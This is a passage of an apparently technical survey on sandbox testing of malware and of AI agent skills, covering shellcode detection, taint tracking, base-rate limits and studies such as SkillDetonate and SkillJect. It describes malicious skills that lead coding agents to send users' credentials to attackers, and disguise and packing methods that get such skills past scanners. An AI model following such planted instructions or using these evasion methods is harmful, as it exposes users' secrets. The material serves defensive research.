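Shellcode usually finds kernel32.dll in three steps. It reads a pointer to a block of information that Windows keeps about each running program. In that block it finds a pointer to data about the loaded libraries, and there it starts going through a list that includes the library. Gene raises an alarm if a run makes these reads in order, whatever instructions it uses. Its emulator has a copy of the memory of a real Windows process, so the reads return realistic values. Gene has three other rules, one for another way of finding kernel32.dll and two for code that searches memory for a second, larger piece of shellcode.

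Gene also detects encrypted shellcode, which must make the same search after decrypting itself. The team reports no false positives in extensive tests or in five months on production networks. However, each of Gene's rules recognises one early step in a particular kind of attack on Windows. Judging a complete program requires broader rules and a machine that supports everything the program was written to do.

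### A complete malware sandbox

Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, ran more than 100,000 programs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that has its own operating system but shares the hardware of a real one. They installed Windows 10 and popular applications on it and filled the disk with common types of files, so that it looked like an ordinary work computer.

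Each program runs on a fresh copy of this machine. The sandbox starts the program, records what it does and then discards the copy. Without this reset, one program could infect the machine, and the next program's report would include the first one's behaviour. A sandbox usually resets by returning to a snapshot, a saved state of the machine's disk and often its memory. Dambra and colleagues kept their snapshots in main memory instead of on a disk, which made resetting faster.

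A tool inserted monitoring code into the program while it ran and logged its calls to the Windows functions that handle files, processes, network connections, background services and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. The resulting report might show that a program copied itself to a new folder, changed the registry so that it would start with Windows, and contacted an unfamiliar website.

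Many sandboxes simulate the network by answering every address lookup and web request with a made-up reply. This prevents the malware from attacking other people's computers. But a program that waits for instructions from its owner won't receive any, and a program that downloads other malware will get a useless file. Dambra and colleagues gave the malware real internet access over a dedicated line and put each machine on its own isolated local network. This didn't help with malware whose server had already shut down.

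The monitoring made programs take 125% longer on average. Earlier research had found that malware runs little new code after two minutes. Two minutes of normal execution takes four and a half minutes with monitoring, so the team allowed five minutes per program. At that rate, one virtual machine can test at most 288 programs a day. According to the paper, the testing institute AV-TEST and the antivirus company Kaspersky each registered over 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022. Running 400,000 programs for five minutes each would keep about 1,400 virtual machines busy around the clock.

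Sandboxes for agent skills have much the same parts, plus an agent and a suitable request to set each skill off.

### Emulator, virtual machine or physical computer

Defenders can also run suspicious programs on bare metal, meaning a physical computer without virtualisation. The three environments differ in how much the defender can observe, how fast they are and how closely they resemble a victim's computer.

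| | Emulator | Virtual machine | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Every instruction and memory access | System calls and memory; single instructions only with extra tools | Network traffic and changes to the disk; more with a monitor on the machine or special hardware |
| Speed | Slow, because software imitates each instruction | Close to normal until monitoring slows it | Normal |
| Reset | Discard the emulated memory | Restore a snapshot | Rewrite the disk and restart |
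| Realism | Low if it imitates only the processor | Complete operating system, but recognisable virtual hardware | Highest |

An emulator suits short pieces of code, such as decryptors, where the defender wants to see every step. A virtual machine is usually better for whole programs because it provides a real operating system and is easy to reset. Bare metal is worth the extra effort mainly for programs that behave differently when they detect a test.

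The boundaries between emulators and virtual machines aren't strict. Some emulators imitate a whole computer and can run Windows, though slowly. Dambra and colleagues combined a virtual machine with a tool that could follow a program closely, which more than doubled the running time.

### Static and dynamic features on the same malware

Dambra and colleagues tested whether running a program, which takes much longer than reading it, detects more malware. They used 67,000 malicious Windows programs (100 from each of 670 families of related malware) and 16,611 harmless ones. They trained some classifiers on static features, such as short byte sequences and readable text in the file, some on dynamic features from the sandbox, such as the files and processes that a program used, and some on both.

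They then tried the classifiers on two sets of malware unlike anything in the training data. One had 18,000 programs from 1,500 other families, and the other had 16,500 programs that antivirus engines hadn't assigned to any family. The table gives detection rates for these two sets and F1 scores for the families in the training data. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct, so it reaches 1 only if both are perfect. When the task is to name a family, the score is an average over the families.

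| Task | Static | Dynamic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate malicious from harmless (F1) | 0.957 | 0.926 | 0.948 |
| Name the malware family (F1) | 0.848 | 0.704 | 0.865 |
| Detect malware from new families | 81.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| Detect malware with no family name | 94.3% | 80.5% | 98.5% |

On known families, static features detected 95.7% of the malware and dynamic features detected 89.2%. Adding the dynamic features made the classifier slightly worse at separating malicious from harmless programs. But the results varied widely between families. Dynamic features identified every sample in 465 of the 670 families, while static features did so in 242. In at least ten other families, dynamic features found almost nothing. Many programs did too little in the sandbox to give the classifier much information, perhaps because they detected the sandbox or couldn't reach their server.

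Dynamic features worked better on new families, probably because new malware still has to do many of the same things as old malware, even if its bytes are different. Combining the two kinds of feature gave the highest detection rate on both sets of unfamiliar malware. These sets contained no harmless programs, so the rates don't show how many false alarms the classifiers would have raised.

Packing made surprisingly little difference to the static classifiers. Known packing or protection tools had processed 22% of the malware in the main collection, but the classifiers did no worse on families with many packed samples. Dambra and colleagues point out that common packers leave parts of a file unchanged, and that some always encrypt with the same key. If every copy of the example script used a key of 1, UFTU would be as good a signature as TEST. A classifier can therefore recognise a packed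 program even when packing keeps an analyst from understanding it. However, the team could identify only known packers, and some of the hard-to-detect malware may have used private ones.

The choice of samples probably helped both the dynamic and the static features. The team left out malware that did nothing in the sandbox, which helped the dynamic features. At least 20 antivirus engines already flagged over 93% of the malware in the main collection, so most of it was well known, which suits static features.

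Vemparala and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2019. Their classifiers often did much better when trained on the Windows functions a program called than when trained on its stored instructions. The choice of static features may explain part of the difference. Dambra and colleagues also used raw bytes, and their classifier relied on these more heavily for packed programs, where most of the real instructions are encrypted.

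Both studies predate agent skills, and Dambra and colleagues tested only 32-bit Windows programs collected in 2021 and 2022. Still, the results suggest that a marketplace could use static scanning to find more copies of known attacks, and that running a skill is more likely to be worth the time when it comes from an unknown publisher and is unlike anything scanned before.

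## Deciding when behaviour departs from what was expected

A sandbox report lists what a program did, but a legitimate program and an attack can produce the same list. Suppose an agent add-on that publishes websites reads the user's pages and a login key, connects to the hosting company and uploads the pages. An add-on that steals the key would also read it and connect to a server. To tell them apart, the defender has to compare the report with a standard, which can be a fixed policy, the add-on's declaration of what it needs, a profile learned from normal runs, or a second run with one input changed.

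### A fixed policy

A fixed policy is a list of things that no program may do, such as sending a secret to an unknown address. The defender writes it before the test, then checks whether any action in the record breaks a rule. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls this policy detection, as opposed to anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual as suspect. A policy needs no examples of normal behaviour, and a person can check each alarm against the rule that triggered it.

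Policies mostly go wrong because the same action can be harmful in one task and necessary in another. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a sandbox with a single fixed policy on three programming scenarios, each with a version that went as the user intended and a version that went wrong. In one, the user asked the agent to add instructions to .bashrc, a file of commands that run when a command-line session starts. The sandbox blocked this because changes to that file are usually a bad sign. In another, the sandbox allowed a tool to send usage data over the network while the agent was working on confidential code. In the third, it let the agent publish a project online whether or not the project contained a private key.

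The team's prototype applies a different policy to each tool call, and it gave the right answer in all six cases. However, the researchers supplied the policies, so the test doesn't show whether a user or a language model could write them reliably.

A policy can also cover an agent's own steps. In *AGENTARMOR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) turn a record of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results into a graph. Some links show which earlier text led to a tool call, and others show where data went. The system labels each item by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, then checks the labels against the policy. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with injected instructions, they report an attack success rate of 3% and a loss of about 1% in useful work. But the system has to infer which text led to which call, and a mistaken link can cause a wrong verdict even if the policy is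 sound.

### Separating reading a secret from sending it away

A list of system calls isn't enough to enforce the rule that no secret may reach an unknown address. The list might show that the publishing add-on read the login key and later contacted a statistics service, but not whether it sent the key. Flagging every program that did both would catch many harmless ones. Searching the outgoing message for the key would miss it if the program had encoded it first.

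Taint tracking solves this by following the data. The monitor labels the key when the program reads it, then labels anything the program calculates from labelled data, so an encoded or compressed copy of the key is labelled too. The monitor raises an alarm only if the program is about to send labelled data off the machine to an address that isn't on an approved list.

The add-on can therefore send the key to the hosting company, which is on the list. It can also send the number of published pages to the statistics service, because that number has no label. If it encodes the key and sends it to an unknown server, the monitor raises an alarm.

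Taint tracking can greatly reduce false alarms. When Ji and colleagues removed it from SkillDetonate, the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, while the detection rate barely changed. Without it, the tool couldn't distinguish a skill that merely opened a sensitive file or a network connection from one that leaked a secret.

A tracker can still label too much or too little. A coarse one doesn't track data inside the program, so it labels everything the program writes after reading a secret, and would wrongly flag the page count. A finer one follows individual values, which slows the program down, and it can still miss a secret that the program never copies. For example, a program could reveal the key by checking each bit and sending "yes" for a 1 and "no" for a 0. The tracker could miss this because neither word is calculated from the key.

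Agents add another difficulty because a language model can read a secret and restate it in different words. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the agent a traceable marker instead of the real secret.

### The content's own declaration

Many add-ons come with a description or a list of permissions. The defender can compare this with the record of the add-on's sandbox run and flag any undeclared behaviour. Unlike a fixed policy, this standard varies by add-on. For example, a publishing tool is allowed to connect to its hosting company, but a spelling checker with no declared network use isn't allowed to connect to anything.

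Honest developers often leave things out of a tool's description. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes content to a file, as its description says, but also sends its own name and the size of the content to a metrics service. That may be acceptable for an open-source project but a leak for a confidential one, so the mismatch alone isn't enough to decide whether the tool is safe to use.

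A dishonest developer can declare too much. If a malicious add-on's description says that it needs the user's login keys and unrestricted network access, stealing the keys won't show up as a departure from the description. The defender therefore needs a policy for rejecting the declaration itself.

Adam and colleagues propose generating the declaration from the tool's code instead of trusting the developer's description. A static analyser lists every effect the code could have, and the agent's software checks this list against the user's policy before each call. For the file-writing tool, the list shows that the content can affect both a file and a network message.

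The analyser can't predict which folder the tool will write to, because the agent chooses the folder when it makes the call. The developer therefore has to wrap the write command in a small sandbox that checks the actual location. The defender also needs proof that the server is running the code the analyser read. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust. The team expects more false alarms for Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse.

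### A learned profile of normal behaviour

A defender can record a program's normal runs and look for departures from them instead of writing rules. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues did this with short sequences of system calls in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). Their detector records the name and order of each call but ignores details such as which file the program opened.

Suppose a small program reads its settings from one file and writes a result to another. A normal run makes the calls open, read, close, open, write, close. The detector looks at sequences of three calls and notes which calls come one and two places after each call.

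| Call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| open | read or write | close |
| read | close | open |
| close | open | write |
| write | close | none |

Suppose an attacker makes the program connect to a server instead of opening the second file. The new run is open, read, close, connect, write, close. The write call still appears because Unix programs can use it for network connections as well as files. The detector compares five pairs of neighbouring calls and four pairs that are two places apart. Of these nine pairs, only the four that include connect are missing from the profile, so the mismatch is 4/9, or 44%.

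A detector that looks k places ahead makes k(L − (k + 1)/2) comparisons in a run of L calls. Here L = 6 and k = 2, which gives 2 × (6 − 1.5) = 9 comparisons.

A profile based on one run is too narrow. If the settings file is missing, the program might harmlessly skip it, and its calls would be open, open, write, close. Two of the five comparisons fail, so the mismatch is 40%, nearly as high as for the attack. The detector can also miss an attack. If someone tricks the program into reading a password file instead of its settings, the calls are the same as in a normal run, so the mismatch is zero.

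Forrest and colleagues used far more data for their profile of sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages, designed to cover as many normal variations as possible, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. With sequences of six calls, the profile had about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other common programs were easy to tell apart from sendmail, with mismatches of roughly 5% to 32%.

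Attacks on sendmail were harder to detect because most of the program kept running normally. Successful attacks caused mismatches of 0.3% to 4.2%. A fault with no attacker, in which two accounts kept forwarding the same mail to each other, caused a mismatch of 1.8%, so no threshold could have caught every attack without also flagging the fault. The team didn't set a threshold or test the profile on a mail server in everyday use, so the results don't include a false-positive rate.

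The team also expected to miss attacks that produce only normal calls, such as taking a file in the moment before the program restricts access to it.

A profile works best for a program that does one job. A coding agent may have good reason to run almost any command, depending on the task. A profile broad enough to allow all those commands would also allow many attacks.

### A second run with one input changed

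The defender can also run the content twice, changing a single input, and compare the two records. To test whether the publishing add-on leaks the login key, the defender could give it a different fake key in each run. If its messages to the statistics service change with the key, it is probably leaking information about it. The comparison would also expose the program that sends "yes" or "no" for each bit, because the sequence of words would change.

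The messages might also change because they contain the time or a random number, so the defender should repeat the first run without changing anything to see how much the record normally varies. If the add-on encrypts its messages, the defender has to inspect them before encryption, because encrypted messages usually differ every time. The test will miss a theft if the defender changes the wrong input. For example, an add-on that steals only browser passwords would behave the same whichever login key it received.

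Both runs should take place in the same environment. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared recordings of related programs using a score that is close to 0 for nearly identical recordings and close to 1 for unrelated ones. For programs from the browser company Opera, the average score was 0.05 to 0.07 for recordings made in the same sandbox and 0.69 for recordings from different users' computers.

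The team also examined a program that launches Roblox games. In one sandbox it downloaded a long list of game files, but in another it created a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet access. A defender who changed an input between those two runs could easily attribute the difference to the input when the sandbox had caused it.

Replay, as in the hiring example, applies the same comparison to text that an agent reads.

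### From the sandbox to users' computers

Researchers can also train a classifier on sandbox recordings, as Dambra and colleagues did. Kaya and colleagues tested how well such classifiers work on real users' computers, where antivirus products also monitor running programs.

They used about a million recordings that one antivirus company had collected from Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The recordings covered about 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs, none of which the company's earlier checks could classify. The team also obtained recordings from two commercial sandboxes, covering about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs. They trained three types of neural network on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. The table gives the best detection rates when the classifier flags 1% of harmless programs.

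| Trained on recordings from | Tested on recordings from | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Sandboxes | about 95% |
| Sandboxes | Users' computers | about 17% |
| Users' computers | Users' computers | about 49% |

Several changes to the training raised the two lower figures only to about 22% and 52%.

One reason for the gap is that the malware on users' computers was harder to detect, because earlier checks had already removed the easy cases. When the team adjusted the sandbox test to match the mix of malware families on users' computers, detection fell from 93% to 63%, even though all the recordings still came from a sandbox.

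Earlier studies often avoided difficult cases by leaving out programs that only a few antivirus engines flagged. When Kaya and colleagues left out programs flagged by one to 19 engines, detection on users' computers rose from about 50% to 67%. Dambra and colleagues also used mostly well-known malware, so their detection rates are probably too optimistic for screening untrusted content.

The classifiers also learned quirks of the sandboxes. One file name appeared in 9% of the recordings from one sandbox, always with malicious programs, apparently because of software installed there. On users' computers it was rare and appeared only with harmless programs. The classifiers also treated very short recordings as suspicious, since malware often stops early when it detects a sandbox, but on users' computers short recordings were no more likely than longer ones to come from malware. Even switching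 to the other sandbox reduced one classifier's detection rate from 95% to between 61% and 70%.

The data are from 2018, cover only Windows and include only about 400 malicious programs for testing on users' computers. The team also used the test data to choose the best versions of each classifier, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

The 63% figure is a better guide than the 17% figure for a screen that runs content in a sandbox and judges it there, because such a screen also receives whatever earlier scanners couldn't classify. A fixed policy avoids the learned quirks, but it still works only if the program behaves in the sandbox as it would on a user's computer.

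### How many alarms are true

The earlier estimate that only about a third of SkillDetonate's alarms would be correct comes from a formula that works with any of these standards. Suppose a test with detection rate d and false-positive rate f examines N items, of which a share q is malicious. It flags dqN malicious items and f(1 − q)N harmless ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N and gives the share of alarms that are true:

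P = dq / (dq + f(1 − q))

The next table applies the formula to a marketplace of 40,000 skills, using SkillDetonate's rates of d = 96.7% and f = 2%. The malicious shares of 1% and 5% are assumptions.

| | q = 1% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 400 | 2,000 |
| True alarms | 387 | 1,934 |
| Missed malicious skills | 13 | 66 |
| False alarms | 792 | 760 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 33% | 72% |

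The test still makes the marketplace much safer when 1% of its skills are malicious, since only about one in 2,900 of the skills that pass would be malicious.

Running only the skills that a scanner has flagged in the sandbox raises q. With the 4% share from the earlier example and Sentry's rates, about two in three alarms would be correct if the sandbox and the scanner make mistakes independently.

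Reducing false positives helps more than improving detection. With q at 1%, perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 33% to 34%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 49%. SkillDetonate's false-positive rate is uncertain because it comes from three false alarms among 150 harmless test skills. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. Across that range, the share of alarms that are true would fall from about 71% to 15%.

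The calculation also depends on what counts as an item. Axelsson considers a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day. He assumes two daily intrusions that affect ten entries each, so one entry in 50,000 is part of an attack. Even if the detector catches all of these entries and wrongly flags just one harmless entry in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are true, and Axelsson expects that the person responsible for security would soon ignore the alarms.

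Screening every web page an agent reads would cause a similar problem. Khodayari and colleagues found injections at about one in 100,000 of the addresses they searched. If a page screen had the same detection and false-alarm rates as SkillDetonate, about one alarm in 2,100 would flag a real injection. The true proportion of pages with injections is probably higher, but there would still be too many false alarms to review by hand. An agent could skip flagged pages automatically, but it would also skip one harmless page in 50.

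## Test-running agent skills and tools before installation

A marketplace can test a skill once, before anyone installs it, so the check can take several minutes, which is too long for an agent waiting for a web page. Skills are therefore well suited to detonation, and Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate to compare detonation with scanning.

Researchers disguised known malicious skills, and most of them then got past most of the scanners. In a separate test, making the same changes to ordinary skills didn't measurably reduce how many tasks coding agents completed. Unlike those scanners, SkillDetonate evaluates a skill by what it does.

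### How SkillDetonate runs a skill

SkillDetonate runs an unmodified coding agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, in a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and processes. In a single session, the agent reads the skill and follows its instructions as a user's agent would. Meanwhile, SkillDetonate records the system calls of every program in the container and controls what those programs receive when they open a file.

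SkillDetonate lets a skill open files in its own folder normally. For files on a list of sensitive paths, such as login keys and password files, it returns a labelled marker like #data1, and the real secret never enters the container. It reports that any other file outside the skill's folder doesn't exist.

A skill can also create files during the run, including new instructions for the agent. SkillDetonate treats everything the skill writes to its own folder as part of the skill. If a file's type suggests that it contains instructions, SkillDetonate passes them to the same agent session, and the agent follows them. Generic decryption similarly waits for the content to unpack itself.

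SkillDetonate then turns the recorded calls into a graph of files and processes. When a process reads a labelled file, every file it writes afterwards gets the label, and so does any process that reads one of those files. The label therefore remains even if the data is encoded or encrypted. Within a single program, SkillDetonate also follows individual values. The language model doesn't need separate monitoring because it receives only the marker. If #data1 appears in something the model writes, the text must have come from the sensitive file.

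Two rules determine the verdict. The confidentiality rule forbids sending labelled data to any network address that isn't on an approved list. Once the agent has read the skill, the integrity rule allows it to write only to approved folders and forbids it to install, download or run a program from an untrusted source. The defender sets all these lists. The verdict doesn't depend on a language model, so a skill can't get a favourable one through persuasive text, although its text can still lead the agent to stop before doing anything harmful.

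### One credential-stealing skill, step by step

Suppose a skill is advertised as a way to tidy spreadsheets, but its instructions have the agent first run a bundled "compatibility check" that sends the user's cloud credentials to a server.

The agent reads the instructions and starts the check, which requests the credentials file. That path is on the sensitive list, so the check receives the marker #data1, and SkillDetonate labels the process. The check encodes the marker and saves the result in the skill's folder. A search of that file would no longer find the marker, but the file has a label because a labelled process wrote it.

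A second program opens the file and contacts a server whose address isn't on the approved list. The graph now contains a path from the credentials file, through the check, the encoded file and the second program, to that server. This breaks the confidentiality rule, so SkillDetonate labels the skill malicious. The attacker receives only an encoded copy of the marker.

If the skill contained no program, only instructions to paste the credentials into a web request, the agent would paste #data1, and that marker would show where the text came from. If the skill arrived packed, its real instructions would appear only during the run. SkillDetonate would then pass them to the agent, and the test would continue as before. A legitimate spreadsheet skill that read the same credentials to fetch a file from the user's cloud storage would pass if the storage company was on the approved list.

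### Detection before and after disguise

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 622 real malicious skills from MalSkillBench and 150 generated ones. The generated skills come from the automated system in *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which adds attacks to ordinary skills. Ji and colleagues also made a disguised and a packed version of every skill, and a fourth version of the SkillJect skills using another team's disguise method.

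The researchers compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's Skill Scanner and with a simple judge, which was the same combination of OpenCode and DeepSeek prompted to say whether the skill was malicious.

| | Cisco scanner | Simple judge | SkillDetonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real skills detected: original | 98.6% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Real skills detected: disguised | 10.1% | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| Real skills detected: packed | 9.6% | 56.6% | 90.5% |
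| SkillJect detected: original | 64.0% | 55.3% | 98.0% |
| SkillJect detected: disguised | 5.3% | 52.0% | 96.7% |
| SkillJect detected: packed | 24.0% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| SkillJect detected: other team's method | 84.7% | 38.0% | 89.3% |
| Harmless skills flagged, all versions | 11.3% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Tokens per skill | 5,600 | 2,600 | 14,100 |
| Time per skill | 21 s | 38 s | 153 s |

On real skills in their original form, the scanner detected more than SkillDetonate. Disguising the skills cut the scanner's detection rate by 88 percentage points and SkillDetonate's by 4. The simple judge also detected disguised real skills fairly well, but it missed over 40% of the packed ones because it only read them.

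The paper reports an average detection rate of 94.8% for SkillDetonate across all four versions of SkillJect. Without the other team's disguise method, the rate is 96.7% (435 of 450 skills), which the paper sometimes rounds to 97%.

Cisco's scanner and SkillDetonate each flagged 2% of harmless skills in their original form, and the simple judge flagged none. The difference in false alarms in the table comes almost entirely from packed harmless skills. Cisco's scanner flagged 30% of these and the judge flagged 38%, while SkillDetonate flagged none, because restoring a harmless skill breaks neither rule. SkillDetonate's advantage would be small in a marketplace where few honest developers pack their skills.

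Testing 40,000 skills at 153 seconds each would take one machine about 71 days, or 71 machines about one day. That's manageable for a marketplace that tests each new version once.

### What each part contributes

Ji and colleagues removed two parts of SkillDetonate in turn and repeated the SkillJect test. Removing taint tracking mainly increased false alarms.

Removing the step that passes new instructions to the agent lowered detection of packed skills from 95.3% to 30%, while detection of original skills stayed at 98%. The agent unpacked the skill, but SkillDetonate never gave it the restored instructions, so in most cases the agent didn't carry out the attack.

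Most misses on real skills occurred because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it, so there was nothing to observe. Other skills needed a server that had shut down, or an access key or account that the sandbox didn't provide. A few ran past the 900-second limit. Ji and colleagues suggest training a test agent that follows every instruction, including those an ordinary agent would ignore or refuse.

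The choice of model greatly affects whether a test run triggers an attack. Jia and colleagues found that an agent ran the hidden program in a SkillJect skill in 95.8% of tests with DeepSeek-V4-flash, 29.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 28.7% with GPT-5.4. These rates come from only 30 skills. Still, a marketplace that tested skills with a less susceptible model would probably see fewer attacks and might pass skills that are dangerous to users of other models.

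A test run can also miss the most obvious attacks. When Jia and colleagues put malicious commands openly in a skill's instructions, none of the ten models they tested carried them out. A sandbox that checks only actions would record nothing harmful, although someone reading the skill would notice the commands immediately.

### How representative the test skills are

Testing with SkillJect probably makes SkillDetonate seem more effective than it would be in practice. SkillJect runs each skill on a victim agent and rewrites the instructions after each failed attack, up to a limit. This removes many of the skills that an agent would ignore, which are the ones SkillDetonate most often misses in the real collection. Jia and colleagues describe a version of SkillJect with 100 base skills and four kinds of attack, which doesn't match the 150 malicious skills in Ji and colleagues' test. Ji and colleagues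 may have used an earlier version with 50 base skills and left out one kind of attack.

The team took its real skills from the 703 in MalSkillBench and kept 622. It excluded the other 81 because it couldn't reproduce their harmful effect in a single Linux container, for example because the effect left no trace in system calls. A marketplace would receive such skills too. If all 81 counted as misses, the detection rate for original skills would fall from 87.6% to about 78%.

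Many of the 703 skills are also copies. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, found only 193 distinct skills among them and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. The 622 therefore contain at most 193 distinct skills, and one widely copied skill could shift any of the detection rates by several points.

Copies may also explain why Cisco's scanner did so well before the skills were disguised. Yang and colleagues found that the scanner's rules alone detected 36.1% of a broader collection of 886 malicious skills. *After the Party* (2026), an audit of the OpenClaw registry, reported detection rates from 22% to 61% for different scanners. In a marketplace with varied attacks, the drop in detection would therefore probably be smaller than the fall from 98.6% to 10.1%.

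Although the paper labels the Cisco scanner "static", the test probably included the scanner's language model, because the scanner used 5,600 tokens per skill and its rules use none. Yang and colleagues found that adding a language model raised the scanner's detection rate to between 88% and 95%, depending on the model. The disguises therefore probably got past a language model as well as fixed rules.

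The 150 harmless items are apparently 50 skills in three versions each, so they provide less information than 150 different skills would. There was one false alarm among the originals, two among the disguised versions and none among the packed ones. With only the 50 originals, the false-positive rate is still 2%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 11%. If the true rate were 11%, only about 8% of alarms would be correct in a marketplace where 1% of skills are malicious.

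Fifty skills are also too few to show how well the approved lists would work across a whole marketplace. Yang and colleagues describe ClawCall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, which a scanner wrongly blocked for sending its access key to the service that issued it. SkillDetonate might block it too if the key were in a file on its sensitive list and the service weren't on its approved list.

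Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms from several detectors. Of these, 36% concerned access to credentials or to settings and other data on the user's machine, and nearly half of those involved normal contact with a service. Taint tracking can show where a key was sent, but someone still has to decide whether it was supposed to be sent there.

Yang and colleagues also tested ways to detect malicious skills without running them. In their best result, a coding agent that inspected each skill's files using a checklist found 93% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. It took half as long as SkillDetonate but used almost seven times as many tokens. They didn't test disguised versions, for which running the skill has its clearest advantage.

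### Sandbox evidence in other studies

Neither Yang and colleagues nor the other large comparison from November 2026 tested SkillDetonate, but the second study measured how much sandbox evidence helps. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) gave a group of language-model agents different kinds of evidence on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that they had set aside while developing the system.

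| Evidence | Detection rate | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 68% | 21 of 60 | 0.70 |
| Content and static findings | 35% | 3 of 60 | 0.50 |
| Content and sandbox record | 79% | 5 of 60 | 0.85 |
| All three | 85% | 5 of 60 | 0.89 |

Adding the sandbox record helped the system find more malicious skills and cut false alarms by three-quarters. With static findings alone, the system labeled too few skills malicious, but combining those findings with the sandbox record helped it find five more malicious skills.

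Their sandbox works differently from SkillDetonate. The agent that runs the skill uses Claude Opus 4.8 and is told to take only safe, reversible steps. It skips anything that could steal data or cause damage, then records what it skipped and why. For example, it wouldn't run the spreadsheet skill's "compatibility check" if it recognised the theft, but it would report that the skill's instructions included it.

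To avoid mistaking a warning for an attack, the system scores each suspicious pattern from 0 to 100 and gives less weight to weaker evidence. An action that actually took place keeps its full score. A skipped action that the system can trace to the skill's own text keeps 70% or more. A general security remark from the agent keeps 45% and can't score above 25. The total is

S = min(100, e + 0.1R + B)

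where e is the highest single score, R is the sum of the others, and B is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent evidence. Suppose the agent skips a dangerous upload that scores 85 and a less serious action that scores 49, and the bonus is 5. The total is then 85 + 4.9 + 5 = 94.9. The language-model agents consider this total along with the other evidence before they give a verdict. The team didn't test how sensitive the results are to these weights.

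The improvement in the table may not come entirely from watching behaviour. The agent in the sandbox runs on a strong model, and its refusals reveal that model's assessment of the skill to the judges. A fairer test would also give the judges Opus 4.8's assessment from reading the skill alone. The sample is also small. Five false alarms among 60 harmless skills give a rate of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 18%.

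Truong-Le and colleagues also tested Cisco's scanner and got very different results from Yang and colleagues. Without its language model, the scanner detected 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if the scanner raised any alert, while Yang and colleagues required at least one serious finding. A scanner's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without its alarm threshold and false-positive rate.

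### Sandbox alarms on a real marketplace

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) better shows how sandbox testing performs on ordinary skills. The study collected 98,380 skills, used static analysis to select 4,287 suspicious ones, and ran those in a sandbox. Of these, 762 triggered at least one warning sign, and two researchers then confirmed 157 of the 762, about one in five, as malicious.

Most of the other 605 were harmless tools that need sensitive access, such as password managers and security-testing programs. They make up about 15% of the candidates the researchers didn't confirm as malicious. That is close to SkillDetonate's 16% false-positive rate without taint tracking, though the two aren't directly comparable because static analysis had already picked out the suspicious skills. Both figures suggest that a sandbox needs to do more than report sensitive actions.

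Even the two researchers' verdicts may have been too harsh. When Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills, they confirmed only 95 as malicious and considered 34 harmless. They judged some of the others risky but well-meant, and couldn't determine the intent of the rest. If experts disagree this often after seeing a skill run, a detection rate of 87% or 97% depends partly on who labelled the test set.

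The study ran only 4.4% of the skills it collected, so it can't show how many malicious ones the static analysis missed. *Beyond Maliciousness* avoids this problem by choosing which skills to run without using any static sign of risk.

### Making the test fit the skill

A sandbox test also needs a task that is likely to trigger any harmful behaviour in the skill. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) first identifies what an attacker might abuse in a skill, then creates a task and environment to test for it. For a skill that organises files, it places a file of fake login details in a folder and asks the agent to tidy the folder, so the test can show whether the skill collects login files.

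The study tested the method on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills. It also used 20 malicious skills that an automated attacker rewrote over several rounds. Static detectors mostly failed after one or two rounds, while the test runs caught at least 19 of the 20 in every round. This agrees with Ji and colleagues' result for disguised skills, although 20 skills are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely.

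*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) runs skills that an earlier check has flagged, using both ordinary requests and hostile ones that try to make the skill misuse files or network access. The researchers relabel a skill from "suspicious" to "malicious" only if the log contains a specific harmful action that they can attribute to it. The hostile requests can also expose an honest skill with weak security, so a harmful result may not mean the skill is malicious. The test agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that may fail to follow complicated instructions, including malicious ones.

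*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) also leaves the final decision to fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules confirm a static finding only if the run reaches the suspicious operation and the record supports the predicted harm. If the run doesn't reproduce the behaviour, the finding remains open. A marketplace that follows this approach needs a policy for skills with open findings, such as holding them back until someone reviews them.

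Companies have also begun to sell test runs. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes SandyClaw, a product from Permiso Security that records an agent's actions, network requests, file changes and attempts to read system settings. SandyClaw decrypts network traffic inside the sandbox to inspect what a skill sends. It then applies several sets of detection rules and a language model to the record.

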